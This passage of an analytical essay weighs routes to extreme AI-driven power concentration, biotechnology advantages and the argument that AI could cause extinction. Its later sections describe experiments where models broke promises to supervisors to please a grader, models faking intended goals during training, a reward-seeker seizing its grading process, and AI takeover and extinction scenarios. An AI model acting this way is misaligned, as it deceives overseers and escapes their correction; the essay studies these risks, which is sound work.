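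Hadshar's profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead, so the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their AI already drafts most proposals and evaluates the options.

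In this story, the state absorbs the company, which then steers the state from inside. Someone looking only for a corporate takeover or only for a dictator would miss this.

The plot requires many powerful people not to notice that they are losing power. Judges, generals, members of Congress and rival billionaires would all have reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours also argues that almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. It adds that AI may not be especially persuasive, and that automated research may not give any company a lasting lead. These are good reasons to doubt the story as a prediction. Resistance would be weakest if each step looked like an ordinary response to China, which is how Apex gets its seats in the story.

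### How likely is each route?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in the Forethought newsletter in November 2026, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. This estimate therefore can't be compared directly with a probability of extinction that makes neither assumption.

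The numbers come partly from the author's gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can help keep the guesses consistent, but it adds no evidence. The author gives wide ranges. The relative sizes of the estimates for each route are probably more informative than the total, because they reflect an argument about who could stop whom.

A majority of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

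- **an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI** (route A1);
- **a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company** (route D2).

In the autocratic route, a ruler who already faces few domestic checks gains the strongest AI in the world. The ruler would first have to overtake the United States, which has the leading AI companies and the chip designer Nvidia. The lead would then have to be large enough for the ruler to overpower other states, some of which have nuclear weapons.

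An alliance between a president or prime minister and an AI company starts with the best AI, so it doesn't need to overtake anyone. Its obstacles are domestic: courts, the legislature, officers who refuse orders, and company staff who might expose the plan. But the company avoids the main obstacle it would face alone, because the person best placed to stop it is its partner.

nonplus writes that "routes involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%", which can be read two ways. If "only" belongs with "leader", the 8% covers company leaders who act without a head of government. If it belongs with "add up", the 8% covers every route in which a company leader takes part, including the alliance. The main reason given for the low number, that a company has to get past its own government, favours the first reading. On either reading, company leaders acting alone account for at most 8 of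 the 23 percentage points, or about a third of the total.

Others are more certain that a firm would lose to a state. *The Three Filters*, an essay from July 2026, says a private company has no chance of completing a superintelligence project and keeping the result, because its government would take the project over. If the government were too incompetent to do so, a foreign state would probably steal the technology and sabotage the company. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering nations. Linch expected the executive branch to gain a lot of control over what the most advanced AI is trained to value, and didn't find this comforting, since it would also concentrate power.

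### Would a government stop a firm?

The argument that governments would stop firms is that a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to act. This assumes that the government would also want to act. Two disputes from 2026 give some evidence, although neither involved a company trying to seize power.

One dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models without restrictions. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days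 to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant risk to the military's supply chain, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government made its formal determination only a week after the meeting. It used a label it more typically gives to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

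Courts then partly restrained the government. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked the wider ban and the order to contractors. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not punish Anthropic in its unrelated business.

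On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Lawyers then advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the same court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

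So the government had the means to hurt a leading AI company, but it did not get what it had asked for. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it remained confident in its position, and it was due to go public on 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195* (2026).

The government's threat also depended on having other suppliers. The military could remove Claude within 180 days because rival models were nearly as good. If one company had the lead that Cotra imagines, a ban might harm the army more than the company. The dispute therefore supports the claim that governments can stop firms while several have similarly good models, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if one firm were far ahead.

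The dispute also reverses the usual picture, in which the company needs restraining. Anthropic was refusing to allow autonomous force and mass surveillance, two of the uses that Davidson and colleagues most fear in a leader's hands. The Pentagon's demand covered only lawful uses, and the dispute doesn't show that it planned anything of the kind. But it is evidence that a company can obstruct a head of government who wants unrestricted AI, and that a government can punish the company severely for doing so. A leader looking for an ally would need only one of several companies to agree.

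The other dispute was about what a government can see. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. Their joint statement of 5 December did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

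This was a request, not an order, and a few days are too few to tell whether the companies will comply, so the statement should not be treated as defiance. More significantly, the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies. An agency that specialises in codes was relying on two private firms to disclose what their AI had found. A company that wanted power would have every reason to keep such a discovery secret, so the claim that governments can see the danger coming looks weaker than the claim that they can act on it.

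Governments may also not want to act. At a White House lunch on 29 September, four days after the Pentagon's victory in court, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that Trump also signed. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. In the same month, the administration defended its power to blacklist an AI company that had refused its terms and endorsed a scheme under which AI companies police themselves. The two are compatible if the administration wanted cooperation from the companies rather than limits on their power.

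### How much of it would be corporate?

If very few people end up in control, a head of government is the most likely to be among them. The Forethought newsletter's estimates support this, and so does the Pentagon dispute, at least while companies remain close competitors. Rule by such an autocrat could still be feudal, but it would not be corporate.

The word "feudalism" fits the alliance between a leader and a company better, though how well depends on which partner is stronger. At first the government has the army, the courts and the power to ban the company from public contracts. Once AI has replaced enough soldiers and officials, those advantages depend on the AI obeying the government, and the company knows more than anyone else about how the AI was trained. A president who had used the company's AI to avoid relying on generals would then depend on the company's loyalty.

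The word "corporate" best fits the slow route, in which elections continue and a company never has to defeat its government. That route could also leave several hundred shareholders, executives and officials in charge, too many to count towards the 23%. The low figure for company leaders is therefore good reason to doubt that a chief executive will overthrow the state, but much weaker reason to doubt that AI companies could come to set the terms on which a state governs.

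## What does control of biotechnology add?

Biotechnology could let wealthy owners buy advantages that nobody could confiscate, such as a longer life or a better memory, whereas a society could in principle take away their company shares, data centres or army. The gap in wealth would then become a gap in health, lifespan or ability, and if the owners could also buy better genes, their children would inherit the advantage.

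The biologist Lee Silver gave this idea its best-known form in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He imagined the United States in 2350, when about a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", descend from people who kept buying genetic improvements for their children. They run the economy and the media, the "Naturals" do low-paid work, and the two groups are becoming separate species. *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), a hostile commentary from the campaign group GM Watch, calls this upper class "a genetic aristocracy". In Silver's story, the division comes from parents wanting the best for their own children and differing in what they can afford, rather than from a tyrant.

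In *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, the historian Yuval Noah Harari put more weight on governments' motives. Twentieth-century states treated and vaccinated the masses partly because armies needed healthy soldiers and factories needed healthy workers. Once machines do the fighting and the work, Harari suggests, an elite could stop paying for everyone else's health and spend the money on upgrading itself. Drago and Laine later made much the same argument about schools. Harari's argument explains why rulers might lose interest in public medicine, but not why voters would let them abandon it.

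### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Clinics have long tested embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. Polygenic screening instead adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score for a disease or a trait such as height. Patients in some countries can already buy it, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*.

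So far the gains from embryo selection look small. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points. They also studied large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

A standard approximation shows what limits the gain:

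gain ≈ σ × *r* × *m* ÷ √2

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 for IQ, and *r*² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. The best of several random draws usually lies *m* standard deviations above the average, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Dividing by √2 allows for siblings being more alike than strangers. For IQ, the formula gives these gains in points:

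| Variation explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 6.3 | 13.3 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from five to a thousand doesn't even triple the gain.

Companies have claimed more than Karavani's figure. In 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect was telling customers to expect a gain of over six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, which would require a score that explained about 14% of the variation in IQ. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal found Nucleus Genomics selling IQ predictions for about $6,000 and Herasight for up to $50,000. Shai Carmi, the geneticist behind the 2019 study, told the newspaper that parents might gain three or four points. Nobody can check these numbers against adults yet. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and notes that most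 of the data come from modelling. Even four points would be hard to notice, since siblings differ by about 12 on average.

Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) showed in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* that the effect on disease risk depends on how parents use the scores. Rejecting only the embryos at very high risk achieves little, but picking the embryo at lowest risk can reduce relative risk substantially. Even so, halving a 1% risk spares only one child in 200. In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) concluded that selection has few benefits.

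Silver's aristocracy would emerge only if these gains accumulated. Suppose that everyone in a rich group selects embryos, gains three points each generation and marries only within the group. After ten generations, or roughly 270 years, the group would be about 30 points ahead. But a child with one parent from outside would inherit only half of the lead. The calculation also assumes that the scores stay accurate, whereas *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that they predict best in populations similar to the ones researchers studied. Embryo selection might help an existing ruling class to justify itself, but it is far too slow to create one within the years or decades over which most of the AI scenarios in this comparison unfold.

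Stronger methods may come. In the 1997 film *Gattaca*, about a society that ranks people by their genes, a geneticist promises parents a child they could never get in a thousand natural conceptions. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that this would take more than a choice among four typical embryos. Scientists may one day grow large numbers of eggs from skin cells, though the table suggests that even a thousand embryos would not produce a new species. Editing would not have this limit, because it could add variants that neither parent has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in Preventive, a company that works on editing embryos. For now, editors would hardly know what to change. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* stresses that polygenic scores are correlational, so a variant can raise a score without causing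 the trait. AI might help to find the variants that cause it.

### Rulers who don't die

Rich people already live longer than poor people. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men outlived the poorest 1% by 14.6 years, without any treatment for ageing. If such a treatment appeared and stayed expensive, the gap would widen. Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten years to healthy life. But no one is documented to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, so a ruler who lives for centuries remains hypothetical.

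No dictator has escaped death, and the political worry is that biotechnology could let them live and rule for longer. In September 2025 an open microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Some dictators' deaths have certainly mattered. Spain became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death, and China turned to market reforms after Mao's.

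Spain was an exception. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. China's regime also survived, despite the reforms. Succession therefore seems to be a weak check on who holds power, though perhaps a stronger check on how they use it.

Longevity would add little to the power of a company, which can already outlive its founders. It would matter more to a dictator with loyal AI. Dictators usually lose power when they die of old age or lose the support of the army, and a ruler who didn't age or need human soldiers would avoid both.

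Such a treatment might not be limited to the rich. Old age accounts for much of what governments spend on health and pensions, so a state that relied on its workers would save money by keeping them young. Harari's argument implies that this motive would fade as machines took over the work. Ordinary people would then depend mainly on their votes to keep their access to the treatment.

### Owning medicines, seeds and data

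An owner could also gain power by controlling treatments or crops that other people need. Owners usually do this with patents, which normally expire 20 years after the application. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer could not grow new crops from the offspring of Monsanto's patented soybeans without permission. In 2015 the patent on the earliest type of these soybeans expired, and the University of Arkansas offered farmers a version they could freely replant.

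Companies can delay competition after a drug's main patent expires. The main US patent on Humira, an arthritis drug, expired in 2016, but its maker, AbbVie, had obtained more than a hundred others, and cheaper copies reached American patients only in 2023. Six extra years of high prices harmed patients and insurers, but a delay of that length is far from permanent corporate control.

The Supreme Court set another limit in 2013, in a case about Myriad Genetics. Myriad held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, and had used the patents to stop other laboratories from selling tests. The court ruled unanimously that a company cannot patent a natural stretch of DNA just for isolating it. It allowed patents on complementary DNA, a laboratory-made version without the parts that cells cut out before making a protein. Rivals started selling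 BRCA tests almost immediately.

But Myriad still had its private database of which mutations are dangerous, built during its years as the only tester, and trade secrets don't expire. Other laboratories responded by pooling their results in ClinVar, a public database, so competitors could wear down even this advantage.

AI might make computing power a more effective barrier than patents. Anthropic recently had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company supplied up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for a 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running at once. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $37,500, which is too much for most individuals but affordable for a university. Claude also used open-source design programs, and a competitor would find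 Claude itself harder to replace than anything else the session required.

### An AI company with its own laboratory

Anthropic has also started doing its own biology research. On 23 September 2026 it introduced a life sciences group with a laboratory, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported the group's first result. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that became the basis of modern gene editing. Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeating pattern in DNA, so a similar pattern was bound to attract attention.

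*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that AI agents ran without people. The agents, running a model called Claude Mythos 5, received a single instruction to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21.5 hours they examined thousands of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for human review. One agent, reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria, found evenly spaced repeats next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does.

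Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had not published but had shared unpublished information with Claude, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might train later models on such information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence settles the matter. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a different complaint from the biologist Lucas Harrington, that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does.

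None of this gives Anthropic control over biology. It published the finding, and the Myriad ruling would stop it from patenting the natural DNA in the United States, though it could try to patent a tool made from it. Mestre was free to stop using Claude, and did. The dispute is more troubling as a sign of what researchers may have to accept. Nobody has shown that Anthropic copied a customer's work, as Butterick expects AI suppliers to do. But a biologist who discusses unpublished results with Claude is now sharing them with a competitor's product, and has little beyond the competitor's word about where they go.

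### The danger of wide access

Spreading biological tools would make it harder for a few owners to control them. It could also help more people cause mass death with an engineered virus, whether or not such a virus could kill everyone. How much danger AI adds depends partly on whether it can teach laboratory skills to people who have none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the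 classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group. The AI group also had more people succeed at each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Across all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

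That is moderately good news about novices in mid-2025. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into a single project, which would make a real attempt harder. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who might get more out of AI because they can recognise a wrong answer.

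The trial is a poor guide to what newer models would do. Its participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task. About a year later, Claude was finding patterns in raw DNA and designing proteins that worked. Those abilities might be of little use to a beginner in the lab, but they are in the area where the 2025 models failed. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial's result as a worst-case estimate.

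AI companies already restrict what the public can ask. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Claude Fable 5, the first public model based on Mythos 5, redirects users with certain biological questions to an earlier model. It also reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they found out. Anthropic's own biology group had access to Mythos 5. A restriction that makes it less likely that someone will create an epidemic at home also lets the company decide which laboratories can use its best AI.

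## Could AI really kill every human being?

Restricting biology questions guards against people who would misuse AI. The best-known argument for extinction is about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, including those of the company that built them. It needs five premises:

1. Companies build superintelligent systems that make and carry out plans.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
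3. Those goals give the systems reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. The systems prevail over the people who try to stop them.
5. The systems do not keep people alive afterwards.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The catastrophe he describes is the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, so he doesn't need the last premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for all five premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

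Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals in code, and many different goals could produce the same scores. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet food and use contraception.

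In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) found gaps at almost every step of that case, though she still considered the risk a reasonable concern. She wrote it three months before ChatGPT's release, and some of her objections hold up better today than others.

### Would the goals be dangerous?

A thermostat has a goal in a weak sense. Grace imagines improving it until it takes every good opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which eventually includes upgrading the house, funding research and building a mining empire. The argument that AI would cause extinction depends on AI pursuing its goals nearly that single-mindedly. Grace thinks customers would mostly prefer milder systems, such as one that reliably tidies a house but never looks for strange new ways to do it. If more single-minded systems caused trouble, buyers would have a reason to avoid them long before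 anyone died.

Grace also described a possible future in which most demand was for tools like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and stop. Developers have instead moved toward agents that carry out longer tasks. The agents that searched a protein database for Anthropic, for example, worked for most of a day on a single instruction. That doesn't make them dangerously single-minded, but companies clearly will pay for systems that choose their own intermediate steps.

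Even if an AI has ambitious goals, they might be acceptable. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile: if an AI's values left out boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that people make such omissions when they write down values from memory, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A neural network trained on photographs of faces rarely leaves it out. An AI that learned values from examples might differ from a given person no more than other people do.

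This is persuasive about what AI can learn, and today's chatbots do discuss human values fluently. But a system can know what people value without pursuing it. Grace allows that a system might understand it is in training and only pretend to have the intended goals, which would defeat her reply because its real goals could then be almost anything.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Researchers have begun to test for a milder, related problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. An automated grader usually decides which attempts succeed. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

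Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and a matching copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

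| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. The 87% was also close to how often the late-training model broke the promise before it saw any documents. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the model's choices between other authorities changed much less.

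Other models may not behave this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on one model, so it is not strong evidence against the o3 result, but it is a reason for caution about how general the effect is.

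A trait like this can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. In a made-up example, a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises to about 23% after one round and 61% after ten. The change in each round follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

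change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is the attempt's chance of success, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait are more likely to succeed. In the first round, dividing the covariance of 0.016 by the average chance of success, 0.52, gives the rise of 3 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the equation closely tracked a small simulated model in which a trait was correlated with reward but did not help earn it. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training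 makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. Højmark and colleagues note that following the grader's preferences scores well across many kinds of task.

Training can spread good traits too. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction also improved its models' scores on broader tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

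These experiments support the premise that AI systems can acquire goals their makers did not intend, but they don't show a model trying to gain power or kill anyone. A model that breaks a promise to get a better score on a coding task may have no goal beyond that task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" and says its own account of how such motives could lead to human disempowerment is speculative. Højmark and colleagues suggest, though, that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the grading process.

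The more immediate problem is that a reward-seeking model may pass alignment tests by behaving well to get a high score. Developers would then learn little about how it would behave when nobody was grading it, or when the graders' opinions no longer mattered.

### Would AI systems prevail?

Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and energy, and a system that people have switched off can't achieve anything. Goals can conflict even if they aren't opposites. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but the two become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

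Grace replies that how hard power is to gain matters as much as how useful it is. Controlling the universe might help someone find love, but nobody looks for love that way because it is far too difficult. An AI directed to raise Amazon's market share might do better by selling things than by fighting humanity. Many goals are also too short-term to justify conquest, just as a player trying to win a timed chess game has no reason to start saving up for better chess lessons.

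This is a good reason to doubt that most goals would lead an AI to attempt a takeover. But the argument requires only that takeover be worthwhile for some systems, and it would be much easier for a superintelligence than for a person.

How much lower depends partly on where human power comes from. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the society he lives in. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would therefore still be far weaker than a society of people. It might also lack property, legal rights and anyone's trust, and it would face people with good AI tools of their own.

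Grace accepts that a group of AI systems with the ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. AI numbers could also grow quickly, because copying software is much faster than raising and educating people. Her objection is stronger against the idea of a sudden takeover by the first superhuman system. If AI improves itself slowly, as technology in general has done, people might get decades of practice at dealing with smaller attempts to gain power.

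Grace also points out that nearly the same argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, gather resources and do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet hardly anyone expects them to cause extinction. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can object, leak documents or resign. That answer becomes less reassuring as companies replace employees with AI, because a misaligned corporation would no longer need willing staff, just as a dictator with AI would no longer need loyal soldiers.

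### RAND's three scenarios

A powerful AI that tried to kill everyone might still fail. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether such an attempt could succeed, leaving aside whether an AI would make it. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, explains that the team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all.

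They judged that an AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But it also concluded that engineered pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger.

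In the third scenario, an AI deliberately heats the planet. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move, even to the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle leave nowhere habitable. The AI would have to organise the production of these gases on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is not out of the question, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

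- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and conceal its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

The team expected the attempt to fail if the AI lacked any of these. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

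The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult for an AI that people could still stop, but much weaker evidence about an AI that had already taken control. Such a system would not have to hide its factories or kill everyone before people reacted. If isolated communities survived one attempt, it could try again a hundred or a million years later.

Taking control can also require far less violence than causing extinction. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed roughly a thousand people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Dutch army surrendered within a day. An AI would have to subdue more than one country, but it would not have to kill most people in any of them.

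Critics can also object that a superintelligence might find a method outside RAND's three scenarios, but nobody can estimate the chance that an unknown method would work. The point about time is a stronger objection because it doesn't require a new weapon. It does assume a successful takeover and an AI with a lasting reason to get rid of people. RAND didn't set out to assess either assumption.

### Would people survive a takeover?

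An AI in control of the world might see people as a threat, because they could try to sabotage it or build a rival. That would be a reason to disarm them and keep them away from advanced computers, but not necessarily to kill them, since people pose little danger to an AI that owns all the weapons and factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on indifference. They argue that an AI would use land, energy and materials for its own purposes, and that its industry would eventually leave the Earth unfit for human life, even if the AI did not hate people. If they are right, RAND's requirement that an AI adopt extinction as an objective is too strict. People have driven many species extinct by clearing forests for farmland, without intending to eliminate the animals that lived there.

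Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, doubt that greater intelligence naturally leads one species to exterminate another. They point to the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and contributed to the extinction of many animals more intelligent than plants. The example shows that intelligence doesn't determine which species survive. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares on a different point, that one species can help wipe out others without intending to harm them.

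Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because AI needs people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen. If AI stopped needing people, their survival would depend on whether it placed any value on human life.

An advanced AI might spare humanity even if it had only a slight concern for people, which it could pick up from training on human writing. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. But an AI would start on Earth, where keeping the air breathable and the farmland intact could slow its early growth. A slight concern for people might not be enough to make it accept that delay, and an AI with no concern for them would have no reason to accept it.

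An AI might also keep a small number of people, perhaps to study them. If ten thousand people survived in a reserve, humanity would have lost all influence over the future but would not be extinct. Current experiments can't show how likely this is, because no existing model is in a position to decide whether humanity survives.

### Six barriers

The path from a faulty AI to extinction runs through several safeguards. For an AI that pursues unintended goals, Sienicki and Sienicki describe six barriers that might fail, roughly in this order:

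1. **Alignment:** the system's behaviour departs from what its designers intended.
2. **Evaluation:** tests miss the problem, or managers ignore the results.
3. **Containment:** the system gains enough access to cause large effects. It may not have to escape, because operators often grant broad access for convenience.
4. **Governance:** companies or regulators allow a dangerous deployment, for example because a company expects its competitors to go ahead anyway.
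5. **Intervention:** people notice too late, lack the authority to act, or shut down one part of the system while others keep running.
6. **Preservation or recovery:** the people, knowledge and institutions that survive the disaster are not enough to sustain a human future.

Extinction would require the sixth barrier to fail completely, leaving no survivors even in remote places. If a group too small to reproduce survived, humanity would not yet be extinct, though it might be certain to die out.

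The order is only illustrative, and some dangers don't require every barrier to fail. For instance, a person who used AI to start a pandemic would not need alignment to fail, because the system would be doing what its user asked.

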